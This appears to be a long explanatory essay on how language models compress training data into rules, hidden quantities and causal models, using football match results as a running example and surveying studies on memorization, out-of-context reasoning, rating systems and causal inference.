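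I(W; S) is the number of bits of information the model contains about the training set, and the bar means "given". Θ stands for the rules and B for the facts that the rules leave open. Z is the complete set of true facts, including those that follow from the rules, and K indicates which facts in Z were in the training set.

For football, the first part would cover clubs' strengths and home advantage. The second would cover what those factors don't determine about the actual scores, such as City's 2-0. The third is what someone who already knew every score could learn from the model about which scores were in its training text. This third part is above zero whenever the model is more confident about those scores than about others, and it doesn't help answer questions about football.

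All three parts share the same capacity. Xu and colleagues extend Guo and Li's result that a model that has b bits per fact and recognizes every true claim must also accept at least 2^(−b) of the false ones. Here b counts only the bits left after storing the rules and the record of the training set. If the rules take up 2 of 10 bits per fact, the minimum rises from one false claim in 1,024 to one in 256. Learning clubs' strengths should hardly interfere with storing results, because strengths need far less space than scores.

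Xu and colleagues trained networks on invented family-like relations to observe this competition. From the plain facts that Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, a rule gives the composed fact that Carol is Alice's grandmother. Each network trained on 24,704 plain facts and, in the main comparison, an equal number of composed facts, which followed from 16, 256 or 6,400 rules. The researchers found the lowest probability each network gave any true fact, then counted the false plain facts to which it gave at least that probability.

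Networks that had to learn 6,400 rules generally accepted more false plain facts than networks of the same size that had to learn fewer rules from the same number of training facts. Larger networks made fewer of these errors, and the largest could avoid them entirely. Small and medium-sized networks usually did best with an intermediate proportion of composed facts in the training data, while large ones were less sensitive to this proportion.

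The results fit the theory, but the error count may exaggerate the effect. The cutoff is the lowest probability the network gives to any fact, composed or plain. A network that is unsure of even one composed fact will have a low cutoff and accept more false plain facts, even if it remembers plain facts as well as before. Xu and colleagues describe the experiments as qualitative evidence and did not measure the three kinds of information separately.

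### From pairs to a ranking

The closest controlled equivalent of training on match results is a study by Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison in Language Models*. They trained networks with 163 million parameters on web text mixed with sentences stating which of two countries is larger, much as a match result states which of two competitors won. At intervals they checked how well three things predicted the network's answers: how often the text had mentioned each country, which country the question named first, and the countries' true areas.

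At first the networks tended to choose the country that the text mentioned more often, a reasonable guess because large countries get more mentions. Later they mostly chose by position, consistently preferring either the first or the last country named. Finally, if the text contained enough comparisons, the true areas predicted their answers. When comparisons made up 0.01 percent of the text, the networks never progressed past choosing by position. At 0.1 percent they learned to compare areas after about 2,500 training steps, and at 1 percent they did so within the first 1,000 steps and skipped the position phase.

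So these measurements showed no stage in which the networks stored pairs. To find out whether the final stage was a large table of pairs, Chan and colleagues trained another network at the 1 percent share and withheld a random fifth of the 23,220 pairs. The true areas came to predict the network's answers about as well on the withheld pairs as on the pairs it had trained on. A plain table of pairs couldn't do this. It would also take 23,220 bits, one for each pair, whereas a complete ranking of the countries takes fewer than 1,400.

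The networks also needed few examples of each pair. At the 0.1 percent share, one pass through the training text includes about a million tokens of comparisons, probably around two sentences per pair. The networks in the biography experiments needed dozens or hundreds of readings to store a fact. A network can learn a ranking much sooner because every comparison involving Brazil helps it place Brazil.

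Chan and colleagues then examined OLMo 2, a family of language models with public training data. These models had trained on natural text without any added comparisons. The 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models never learned to compare areas. The 13-billion model learned to after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion model after about 400 billion. At the end of the main stage of training, the largest model was right about 85 percent of the time. Area comparisons are probably scarcer in web text than match results, so a model might learn clubs' strengths at a smaller size.

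The small networks never completely lost their bias toward frequently mentioned countries. Even late in training, they were more accurate when the right answer was the country mentioned more often. A language model that learns clubs' strengths in the same way could overrate famous clubs, particularly those that are no longer as good as their reputation.

### Match results are mostly noise

Modular sums, family relations and areas all follow exact rules, so Brazil is larger than France in every correct comparison. The regression problems come close, with noise making up only about 3 percent of the variation in the outputs. But City don't beat Leeds every time, and knowing clubs' strengths removes only about 6 percent of the surprise in football scores.

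Once a network can calculate answers with an exact rule, weight decay can remove the stored answers without harm. Clubs' strengths aren't enough to calculate the exact score of a match, so a network that reads about the match often enough should end up with both the strengths and the score.

A rule that explains so little also needs more data before it is worth learning. The rule for modular addition saves 6.8 bits on each sum, while the team strengths in football save 0.26 bits on each match. If both were equally hard for a network to represent, the football rule would need about 26 times as many cases to become worthwhile. In this respect, a season of scores is less like modular addition than like the random answers Varma and colleagues used to force their networks to memorize.

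The invented language is a better guide to noisy results, because its grammar leaves the choice of words to chance. Heavy memorization made the networks worse at predicting new sentences in that language. But the essay on memorization describes many cases in which a network stores peculiarities of its training data and still predicts new cases well, because those details affect its answers only near the examples they came from. Storing exceptions can even protect a rule. Suppose Leeds upset City in a cup final and a thousand articles mention it. A network that can't store the result will lower its estimate of City's strength at every mention, as if City had lost a thousand times. Once a network has stored the result, further mentions have little effect on that estimate.

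## Inferring hidden quantities from results alone

A network that represents clubs' strengths has to infer them from many separate match reports. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, uses *out-of-context reasoning* for cases where a language model reaches a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning, none of which appears in its context. In the *inductive* kind, the model infers a hidden quantity from evidence scattered over many training documents, none of it in the prompt. Evans suggests that some of this reasoning could happen during training, as the model finds a way to compress the data.

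In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) introduced this idea and ran the first systematic tests of it. They *fine-tuned* two OpenAI chat models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which means they trained the finished models further on a smaller, specialized set of documents. In each task, a hidden quantity determined what the documents contained, but no document stated it. The researchers then asked questions that looked quite different from the documents and that a model could answer reliably only if it had learned the hidden quantity.

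### Single coin flips

The coin task most resembles match results, because chance affects every outcome. Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and 8 of GPT-4 on documents that each contained a few lines of code that flipped one of four coins, followed by the output. The coins had meaningless names, such as KLS. The code came in 15 versions, including one that printed H or T and another that printed "success" if the coin matched a bet. Two coins were fair, one favored heads, and one favored tails just as strongly. The biased coins landed on their favored side 70 percent of the time for half of the models and 80 percent for the other half. Each model made four passes through 6,000 documents, 1,500 per coin.

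Memorizing single results is useless here because nothing distinguishes one flip of KLS from another, whereas a network can attach a football score to the date of the match. If KLS lands heads 80 percent of the time, the same code appears with one output 80 percent of the time and with the other 20 percent. A model could still store a separate frequency for each of the 15 versions of the code. By Grünwald's rule for how many bits adjustable numbers take, this would take about 50 bits per coin, while a single bias for all 15 versions would take about 5. For an 80 percent coin, either method would save far more bits than it takes.

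Separate frequencies would not help with new kinds of questions. The table shows the questions and how the models did.

| Question | Baseline | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this coin more or less likely to land heads? | 50% | Above baseline | Good |
| Should you bet 25 or 75 on heads? | 50% | Above baseline | Good |
| Which of the four coins should you flip to get heads? | 25% | Above baseline | Good |
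| Is this coin fair or biased? | How often the model calls fair coins biased | No better than baseline | Good |
| Is the bias 70 or 80 percent? | 50% | Slightly above baseline | Slightly above baseline |
| Write code for this coin, including its chance of heads | The same answers scored against every coin's bias | Above baseline but low | Above baseline but low |

When asked to choose between 70 and 80 percent, every model leaned toward 80. But the models trained on 80 percent coins leaned further, and this difference was enough to classify 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models correctly. If the GPT-3.5 models' leanings were unrelated to their training, a cutoff that separated them this well would exist only about once in 10,000 tries. Even an ideal statistician needs 122 flips to tell a 70 percent coin from an 80 percent coin nine times out of ten. The models must therefore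 have combined evidence from many documents.

However, the models' probabilities were poor forecasts of the next flip. They gave the favored side a probability of about 97 percent for an 80 percent coin and about 82 percent for a 70 percent coin. A forecast of 97 percent for an 80 percent coin has an average surprise of 1.05 bits, worse than the 1 bit from treating the coin as fair. Treutlein and colleagues don't know why this happens, but they suggest that the earlier training that turns a language model into a chat assistant may push its probabilities toward extremes, or that OpenAI's undisclosed fine-tuning procedure may be the cause.

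This makes the low scores on exact biases hard to interpret. The models may have reported their learned biases inaccurately, or they may have learned the wrong biases and reported those accurately. When Treutlein and colleagues rescored the code answers against the biases the models had actually learned, GPT-4's score rose and GPT-3.5's fell.

### Biases a model can use but not state

*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) separated these two possibilities in a similar experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. The experiment used 100 coins with biases between 10 and 90 percent, and each training document contained a string of 100 flips instead of a single flip. For half of the coins, other documents stated the bias.

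The fine-tuned model could produce sequences of coin flips with about the right share of heads, but it could not accurately state a coin's bias unless its training data had stated it. For 40 coins whose biases were not stated in training, its answers had an R² of −0.40, which means that guessing the average bias for every coin would have given a smaller total squared error.

Pres and colleagues then rewarded the model for stating biases that made its own flips probable. They never told it the true biases of the 40 coins, yet R² rose to 0.60. For ten other coins they left out of this step, the R² between the stated biases and the model's own flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64. The model had evidently stored something close to each coin's bias all along, in a form that shaped its flips but not its answers to questions. Similarly, a language model that poorly describes how strong Leeds are may still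 use their strength to predict a score.

### Unknown cities and functions

In the city task, the hidden quantity was a city's location. Treutlein and colleagues gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos code names such as "City 50337". They fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 documents per hidden city. Half of the documents gave its distance from a known city, and half gave a compass direction. The 500 known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometers from the hidden one, so that no document revealed its location. Each distance contained a random error of up to 200 kilometers, to keep the model from matching it with a figure in its earlier training data.

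For known cities more than 2,000 kilometers away that were not in the training documents, the predicted distances were off by 283 kilometers on average. The predictions were less accurate for closer cities, probably because the models had trouble giving distances shorter than any they had trained on.

A model could make the long-range predictions without working out where the hidden city is. If it has stored the city's distance to Sydney and knows that Canberra is near Sydney, it can give almost the same distance for Canberra. The questions about the city itself are better evidence that the models inferred its location. The models gave the city's real name 56 percent of the time when asked for it. No training document mentioned food or countries, but when the models were asked to pick a common local food from five options, with the other four from neighboring countries, they gave the right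 one a probability of 57 percent.

In the function task, the models learned 19 simple functions, such as adding 14 or dividing by 3 and rounding down. Each function had a random six-letter name, and the documents showed its output for whole numbers between −99 and 98. The 96,000 documents repeated each pair of input and output about 13 times on average, so a model could have answered every training question by memorizing the pairs. But the models could also write correct definitions for most of the functions, which they could not have copied from memorized pairs.

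The models' success was erratic. They defined "subtract 1" correctly about 65 percent of the time but showed no sign of being able to define "add 5", often answering "add 1", "add 2" or "add 3" instead. They also had trouble with functions that combine multiplication and addition. In a separate run they could define "add 883", so the difficulty wasn't large numbers.

The models could also work backward from an output to the input, even though the documents always gave the input first and language models that learn a fact in one direction often can't recall it in the other. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the models learned the function itself and used what they already knew about inverting functions.

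### Evidence against lookup

A fine-tuned model could also get an answer right by habit, for example by saying "Paris" to any question about an unknown city. For most of the open-ended questions, Treutlein and colleagues therefore measured how often the model gave the same answer when asked about a different code name. The models had to beat this rate, which a general tendency to answer "Paris" would raise as much as their score.

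This leaves a subtler form of lookup, in which the model stores the training examples separately and combines them only when asked a question. Treutlein and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 could do this by putting up to 200 relevant documents in its prompt, without fine-tuning it. It did worse than the fine-tuned models on every task, and no better than the baseline on coins and cities. Going from 10 examples to 200 made little or no difference. With 200 flips, an ideal statistician could tell a 70 percent coin from an 80 percent one 95 percent of the time, so the prompt held enough information. If GPT-3.5 couldn't combine the examples when they were all in its prompt, the fine-tuned models probably didn't combine them from memory, which suggests that the inference happened during training.

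This is indirect evidence, though. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and a model that could count the flips first would probably do much better. GPT-4 also made better use of examples in the prompt than GPT-3.5.

Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, found one reason why training and prompting can give different results. They taught small transformers the order of seven images using only adjacent pairs. When the order stayed the same throughout training, the networks could also compare images that were further apart, and they were most accurate on the most distant pairs. Other networks had to read a new order from each prompt. They learned to find the matching pair in the prompt and copy its label, which doesn't work for pairs that aren't in the prompt. But networks first trained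 to fit straight-line relationships from examples in the prompt could also use the prompt to compare distant images.

### What the models already knew

GPT-3.5 had learned geography, arithmetic and probability before these experiments. In the city task, the instructions also stated that the code names stood for real cities, so the model had to select from cities it had already learned about, and its answers were strongly biased toward famous ones. When the hidden city was Ankara, the fine-tuned models tended to answer Istanbul, even if the documents included distances to nearby Turkish cities. Treutlein and colleagues therefore used only very well-known cities.

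The mechanism also seems to depend on existing concepts. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), Wang, Engels and colleagues repeated the city and function tasks on Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google. They used a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. When they put the added parameters in a single layer, these added almost the same vector to the model's internal state whatever the text said. Training a single vector directly, and adding it wherever the code name appeared, worked about as well. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) also used a single vector to recover behavior that a model had learned in fine-tuning.

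Wang, Engels and colleagues propose that the model already represents a city such as Tokyo, and that the learned vector moves the code name toward that representation. This remains a rough hypothesis. The learned vectors didn't resemble the difference between the model's own vectors for the real name and the code name, and repeated runs produced rather different ones. The researchers also found that fine-tuning every layer almost completely failed on the city and function questions, probably, they think, because it overfitted the training data.

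They did not test coins, but the hypothesis would help explain why exact biases were so hard to report. A model already has a concept of Tokyo and probably one of a coin that favors heads, but it may have no concept as distinct for a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time. The same would apply to the strength of an unfamiliar football club.

Some regularities, such as home advantage, also have no name in the text that a model can attach them to. Treutlein and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on the outputs of two unnamed functions, chosen at random for each document. The models identified the pair more often than the baseline, but their scores were low.

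Larger models seem to be better at this kind of inference. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both, even though on three of them it was no better at predicting the training data. The two models may differ in more than size, and newer models replaced both long ago, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues tested two smaller models on chains of relations, such as inferring that a is less than c after training on "a < b" and "b < c". They trained only the vectors for the new symbols. On two-step chains of equalities, Llama-3-8B scored 0.62 and Mistral-7B 0.65, against a baseline of 0.5. On four-step chains, both were close to the baseline.

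All these fine-tuning documents were also about the quantity in question, whereas match results are scattered among unrelated web text. Chan and colleagues' experiment on country sizes is more realistic in this respect, because the comparisons their networks learned from made up a tiny share of the text.

### Team strength from results

Sports rating systems show that gradient descent can recover strengths from single results. Suppose each team has a strength θ, and team i beats team j with probability

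p = 1/(1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which ignores draws. Let S be 1 if team i wins and 0 if it loses. The slope of the surprise with respect to θᵢ is then proportional to p − S, so a step of gradient descent changes θᵢ by

η(S − p)

where η is the step size, and changes θⱼ by the opposite amount. An unexpected win therefore raises a team's strength more than an expected one.

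The Elo system, which rates chess players and many sports teams, uses the same update on a different scale. As *Machine Learning for Soccer Match Result Prediction* (2024) describes, each team generally starts at 1,500 points, and a constant K sets how far one result can move its rating. If K is 20, a team rated 100 points above its opponent has an expected score of 64 percent. A win raises its rating by 7.2 points, and a loss lowers it by 12.8. *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) points out that this amounts to training a one-layer neural network on results. Such a network learns team strengths from one result at a time. The only reason it keeps no record of the matches is that its designers gave it one number per team and nowhere to store scores.

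*Soccer Team Vectors* (Müller, Langer and colleagues, 2019) represented each club with two vectors, usually of 16 numbers each, one for winning and one for losing. The training data covered 29,529 matches between 378 European clubs and included only the teams, the season and whether the match was a home win, an away win or a draw. Each win moved the winner's winning vector toward the loser's losing vector, and each draw moved the two clubs' winning vectors toward each other. Clubs that often beat the same opponents therefore ended up close together, and the club nearest to Barcelona was Real Madrid.

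Müller and colleagues ranked clubs by comparing these distances for every pairing. Real Madrid and Bayern Munich were near the top of one list, and Toulouse and Cardiff City were at the bottom. The vectors contained no information about money, but they also predicted clubs' market values better than conventional season statistics. This suggests that the vectors captured real differences in strength, although predicting a club's value is an easier test than predicting its next match.

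Language models have no vectors designed for this purpose, but small transformers can form something similar. In *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, Singh (2026) trained one-layer networks on comparisons between neighbors in a hidden ranking of 10 to 20 items. At their best, the networks could also compare distant items, and their vectors for the items lay roughly along a line in rank order. With 15 items, position on the line correlated at 0.96 with true rank.

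Singh explains this by weight decay. Suppose the network compares items by their positions s along one direction, and each item must lie at least a distance γ above the one below it. Any part of an item's vector that points in another direction makes the vector longer without helping the comparison, so weight decay removes it. The shortest vectors that still satisfy the condition put item i at

sᵢ = γ(i − (N − 1)/2)

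with the N items numbered from 0. The result is a line of evenly spaced points, centered on zero. In the experiments, the line never formed without weight decay, and with it the order partly broke down again after more training.

Singh's comparisons were always correct, so they contained no information about the size of the gaps between items. Football results do contain it, because they are noisy. Upsets make clubs' strengths harder to learn, but how often they happen shows how far apart two clubs are. In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap is 2.2 if one club beats another nine times in ten, but only 0.4 if it wins six times in ten.

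The best evidence of skill estimation in a language model comes from chess. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) examined a model trained on the text of chess games. A simple classifier could use the model's internal state between moves 25 and 35 to distinguish White players with Elo ratings below 1,550 from those above 2,050. It did significantly better on the trained model than on an untrained one. But the chess model can estimate skill from the game's moves, while a model predicting a football score may have only the clubs' names.

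No published study seems to have trained a language model on single match results between unfamiliar clubs and then tested whether it could tell which club is stronger. Real leagues would make this harder than the coin task. Each coin had 1,500 flips and a fixed bias, but a Premier League club plays 38 matches a season and its strength changes from year to year. Even if every opponent were equally good, collecting the 122 results needed to tell a club that wins 70 percent of its matches from one that wins 80 percent would take more than three seasons. Results against different opponents can help the model estimate a club's strength only if it also estimates how strong those opponents are.

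## Whether the most compact model of results is a causal one

A coin's bias, which fine-tuned models inferred from single flips, has only one plausible causal relation to the flips. A club's strength correlates with its budget, crowds and past success, and a model can use any of these to predict results without representing which causes which. A learner that compresses results well will therefore end up with a causal model only if incorrect causal models take more bits to encode than the correct one.

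### Two stories about money and strength

Suppose two clubs, the Reds and the Blues, play each other once a season, and newspapers report their budgets and the result. In half the seasons the Reds have both the larger budget and the stronger team, and in the other half the Blues have both. The stronger team wins 70 percent of the matches, and there are no draws.

Money may make a club stronger, since the owners set the budgets and the richer club hires better players. The cause may also run the other way, if one club produces a good group of young players and sponsors and fans then pay more. The last row of the table shows what would happen if a wealthy fan made the Blues the richer club in a season when the Reds started out stronger.

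| Event | If money buys strength | If strength brings in money |
|---|---|---|
| Reds are richer and win | 35% | 35% |
| Reds are richer and lose | 15% | 15% |
| Blues are richer and win | 35% | 35% |
| Blues are richer and lose | 15% | 15% |
| Blues win after the gift | 70% | 30% |

Both stories use the same two numbers, 50 and 70 percent, so they take equally many bits to state. They also give every ordinary season the same probability, with an average surprise of 1.88 bits. Explanations that match in this way are *observationally equivalent*. Even a million more ordinary seasons wouldn't distinguish them, but matches played after such gifts would. On those matches, a forecaster with the right story averages 0.88 bits of surprise and one with the wrong story averages 1.37, so ten matches provide enough evidence, on average, to favor the right story by about 30 to 1.

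Yuan and Liu (2026) give a physics example of the same problem in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, in which an object circles a fixed center. Its path could come from gravity, which weakens with the square of the distance, or from a spring-like force, which grows with distance. If the two forces are equal at the object's distance from the center, they produce the same circle at the same speed, so you couldn't tell which is at work even from an endless, perfectly accurate recording. But releasing the object from rest at twice the distance would distinguish them, because the spring would pull it inward eight times as hard as gravity would.

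Yuan and Liu express this in bits. Choosing between two equally likely laws takes one bit, and the circular orbit supplies none. With the measurement noise they assume, a learner could identify the right law about three times in four from a single reading shortly after the release, and about 98 or 99 percent of the time from ten releases. They also prove, for a broad class of possible worlds, that a learner can recover the law only if permitted experiments can distinguish every pair of candidates. This limit applies to any learning method, including a perfect compressor.

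### Why the true causal story may be shorter

The example of the two clubs contains very little detail. With more detail, the right story can have a shorter description. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008) developed this idea into a general principle in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*. They measure length by *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K, which is the number of bits in the shortest computer program that produces a given output. This is an idealized description length in which the code can exploit any pattern.

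If X causes Y, their principle is that

K(P(X, Y)) = K(P(X)) + K(P(Y | X))

up to a constant. P(X, Y) gives the probability of every combination of cause and effect, P(X) describes how the cause varies, and P(Y | X) describes the mechanism that turns the cause into the effect. The equation holds when the cause and the mechanism contain no information about each other, so that describing them separately wastes no bits. Janzing and Schölkopf compare them to a source that sends out values and a machine that processes them. If knowing the design of one helped to describe the other, there would have to be some further connection to explain it, such as a shared designer.

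Their main example has a yes-or-no cause that shifts a bell curve. In football, the cause could be a rich owner. Suppose half of all clubs have one, and a club's points for the season follow a bell curve centered on 62 with a rich owner and on 42 without. Describing this from cause to effect takes three numbers: the midpoint μ (52), the shift λ (10 points to either side), and the width σ of the curves.

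Going from effect to cause, the description begins with the distribution of points over all clubs, which has two humps and needs the same three numbers. It then gives the probability that a club with y points has a rich owner, which is

1/(1 + e^(−2λ(y − μ)/σ²))

This S-shaped curve has its midpoint at μ again, and its slope depends on λ/σ². Describing the two parts separately takes five numbers instead of three. The repetition is also suspicious because, if high points totals attracted rich owners, the curve could have had any midpoint and slope, and with almost any other values the clubs with rich owners would not form a bell curve.

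This is probably the best argument that good compression leads to causal models, but the advantage it gives them can be small. Janzing and Schölkopf prove that the wrong direction takes at most twice as many bits as the right one, up to a constant. If the right description takes 60 bits, the wrong one takes at most about 60 more, however many results the text contains. A code that describes both parts together can avoid even these extra bits by encoding the shared numbers once. *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021) explains that the total complexity of two objects is the same whichever is described first, so choosing a direction requires the additional assumption that mechanisms are independent. A network that only has to predict well need not keep the two parts separate.

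The argument also assumes that no hidden factor affects both variables. A big city could give its club more money and more talented children to recruit, in which case neither money nor strength need cause the other. Janzing and Schölkopf suggest that description length can sometimes reveal a hidden factor, and give an example in which including it halves the number of bits. If no one-way causal model gives the shortest description, they infer another structure, such as a hidden factor or a loop. Football clubs probably have a loop, since success earns prize money, which buys players.

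When budget and strength always move together, the shape of the relationship can still indicate which one causes the other. Daniušis, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *Inferring deterministic causal relations*, studied pairs of variables in which each exactly determines the other. Suppose budgets are spread evenly between 100 and 500 million, and extra money improves a poor club a lot but a rich one very little. Strengths will then bunch near the top, where the curve is flat. If strength determined budget instead, it would be a coincidence that strengths bunched where the curve is flat. If strength rises in proportion to budget, there is no bunching, so the shape doesn't indicate a direction. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014) notes that the method needs a strongly curved relationship and little noise. Football results are nearly all noise, so a learner would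 have to estimate strengths very accurately to detect the curve.

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so any real learner uses a substitute. *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory* (2009) also reports the objection that nobody can fully determine a probability distribution from data, which makes the principle hard to test.

### Many sets of conditions

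The argument becomes stronger when the text covers many leagues. Janzing and Schölkopf note that a causal mechanism stays the same when the distribution of its inputs changes. Suppose a club's budget affects its strength in the same way in 50 leagues, but budgets are distributed differently in each. A description from cause to effect needs 50 budget distributions and one mechanism. A description from effect to cause needs 50 strength distributions and 50 rules, because the rule for inferring a club's budget from its strength differs between leagues. If each item takes 20 bits, the first description takes 1,020 bits and the second takes 2,000. A code could save bits by calculating the 50 rules from the one mechanism, but it would then contain the causal mechanism.

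Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a related result for agents that make decisions. Their agent is told about a change in its environment and must then act well without retraining. Its *regret* is how much worse it does, on average, than the best possible policy. If its regret stays low under a sufficiently large set of changes, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects its success. The errors in that model shrink to zero as the regret does.

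The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its choice. Take a bettor who can back either club at even odds. Suppose that criminals fix the match for the Reds with probability q, and that otherwise the wealthy fan makes the Blues richer and the match is played fairly. If the bettor switches from the Blues to the Reds when q passes 2/7, or about 29 percent, the bettor must think the Blues would win a fair match after the gift 70 percent of the time, because 5/7 of 70 percent is 50 percent. So this bettor believes that money makes a club stronger. By asking about enough combinations of changes, an observer could work out every causal relationship that matters to the bet.

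A language model trained on past results doesn't meet the theorem's premise. It is trained to predict well under the conditions that occurred, and both stories about the clubs predict those results equally well. The theorem shows what an agent must have learned if it copes with the changes, but it doesn't show that training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt say that an agent can't learn a causal model, and so can't adapt, if its training data doesn't determine one.

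Real records contain some changes in conditions, such as the season without crowds. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with a smaller set of changes to have learned part of the causal model. But their proof covers changes to every relevant variable, separately and in combination, and a league's history includes very few of those changes.

### A transformer that predicted orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained only to predict had learned the law behind its data. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the positions of the planets and the sun at regular intervals. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on these sequences, a total of 20 billion tokens. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. Its squared error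 one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that assumed the planets hadn't moved.

Newton's law gives the force between the sun and a planet as proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should need only a few examples to learn to predict this force. They fine-tuned their network on 1 percent of the true forces in our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its answers. Five samples of systems produced five different formulas, all meaningless. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and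 velocities led to Newton's law every time.

In a broader test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the network on 100 small datasets, each based on a different simple function of the planets' masses, positions and velocities. The copies often gave similar answers for very different physical states and different answers for similar states. The researchers conclude that the network had learned a collection of special-purpose rules.

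Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello, a board game in which players turn over each other's pieces. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always chose legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board. The networks had kept enough information about the board to predict the next move, but had lost some of the rest.

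*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to the way the experiment represented positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. It never learned this accurately, which would make it hard to calculate a distance, let alone a force. Liu and colleagues used a simpler dataset with one planet per system, gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise to the inputs in training so that small errors wouldn't build up.

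What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they could use. The table shows how accurately a linear formula could predict two kinds of quantity from the networks' internal activations.

| Past positions available | Force on the planet (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network calculated something very close to Newton's force when given only two positions, but with 100 it seems to have fitted an ellipse and continued along it, as Johannes Kepler's laws of planetary motion would suggest. The networks that used this noncausal method also predicted more accurately far ahead, because noise in any single position affected them less. Vafa and colleagues avoided this kind of evidence, which comes from reading a network's internals, because a network can contain a quantity without using it.

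Using Newton's law of gravitation couldn't have improved the network's predictions on the original data either. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pulls on one another and generated each orbit as an exact ellipse, using Kepler's equation to find the planet's position at any time. A planet's mass also has almost no effect on its own orbit, so the network could hardly have learned the masses from the positions. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it again failed to recover the law, but two bodies on their own still move in exact ellipses.

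In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post about the study, Liu argues that several models of the world can be equally good when there is only one task. For example, people can catch a ball without knowing any mechanics. But Newton's laws cover both elliptical orbits and chaotic systems, and fitting ellipses fails for the latter, so Liu expects more varied tasks to favor Newton's laws. This resembles the argument about 50 leagues. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) provides some support. Two video models trained from scratch fitted the data more closely than models with broader earlier training, but failed on poses and scenes that the others could handle.

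Networks sometimes learn the standard physics. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes a study of a transformer trained on a simple oscillator, such as a weight on a spring. The network's internal state contained the *matrix exponential*, which physicists use to calculate the weight's next position and speed from its current ones. When the researchers edited this quantity, the predictions changed as the formula implies. For an oscillator, this method also takes little computation, so the network had no easier alternative to learn.

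### Learners with limited computation

A causal model can be short to state and still take too long to run. Kolmogorov complexity ignores this, because it counts the bits in a program but not the time the program takes. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, therefore consider only programs that finish within a time limit T. Among these, they choose the program P that minimizes

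|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length and the second term is its expected surprise on the data X. This is minimum description length with a time limit. They call the length of the best program the *epiplexity* of the data, and its expected surprise the *time-bounded entropy*. Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner with that much computation can extract, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to it.

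A pseudorandom number generator, a short program that expands a short secret number called the seed into a long string of digits, shows why the time limit matters. With unlimited time, a learner could try every seed and find the one that produced a given string. A million binary digits from a 256-bit seed therefore contain at most about 256 bits of information beyond the program. Finzi and colleagues prove that if the generator is secure, the same string has almost a million bits of entropy and almost no epiplexity for any learner with a realistic time limit. The process that caused the digits is very simple, but such a learner can't find or use it.

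In other cases, the learner finds a model that differs from the underlying process. The Game of Life simulates a grid of cells, each live or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. These rules fit in a sentence, but using them to predict the grid 400 steps ahead means updating every cell 400 times. Some patterns persist, including the *glider*, a group of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. A learner that recognizes gliders can move each one 100 cells diagonally, if nothing is in its way. It also needs to know the other common patterns and what happens when they collide, so its model is much longer than the rules. Finzi and colleagues emphasize that a learner can extract more structure this way than there is in the process that generated the data.

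The model of gliders is still partly causal. It correctly predicts what would happen if someone added another glider to an empty part of the grid. It may fail if someone changes one cell inside a glider, because the result might not be a pattern it includes. Limited computation therefore still allows some causal models, but it favors ones that describe large-scale patterns and work only for changes at that scale.

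### Voters and polling averages

A detailed causal model of an American presidential election would represent how about 150 million voters respond to prices, news, candidates and one another. Finzi and colleagues cite the usual estimate that a network uses about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. A network with 100 billion parameters would therefore have about 1,300 operations per voter when it predicts the token that names the winner, even if it did nothing else. It would also need data on each voter's circumstances, which no newspaper reports.

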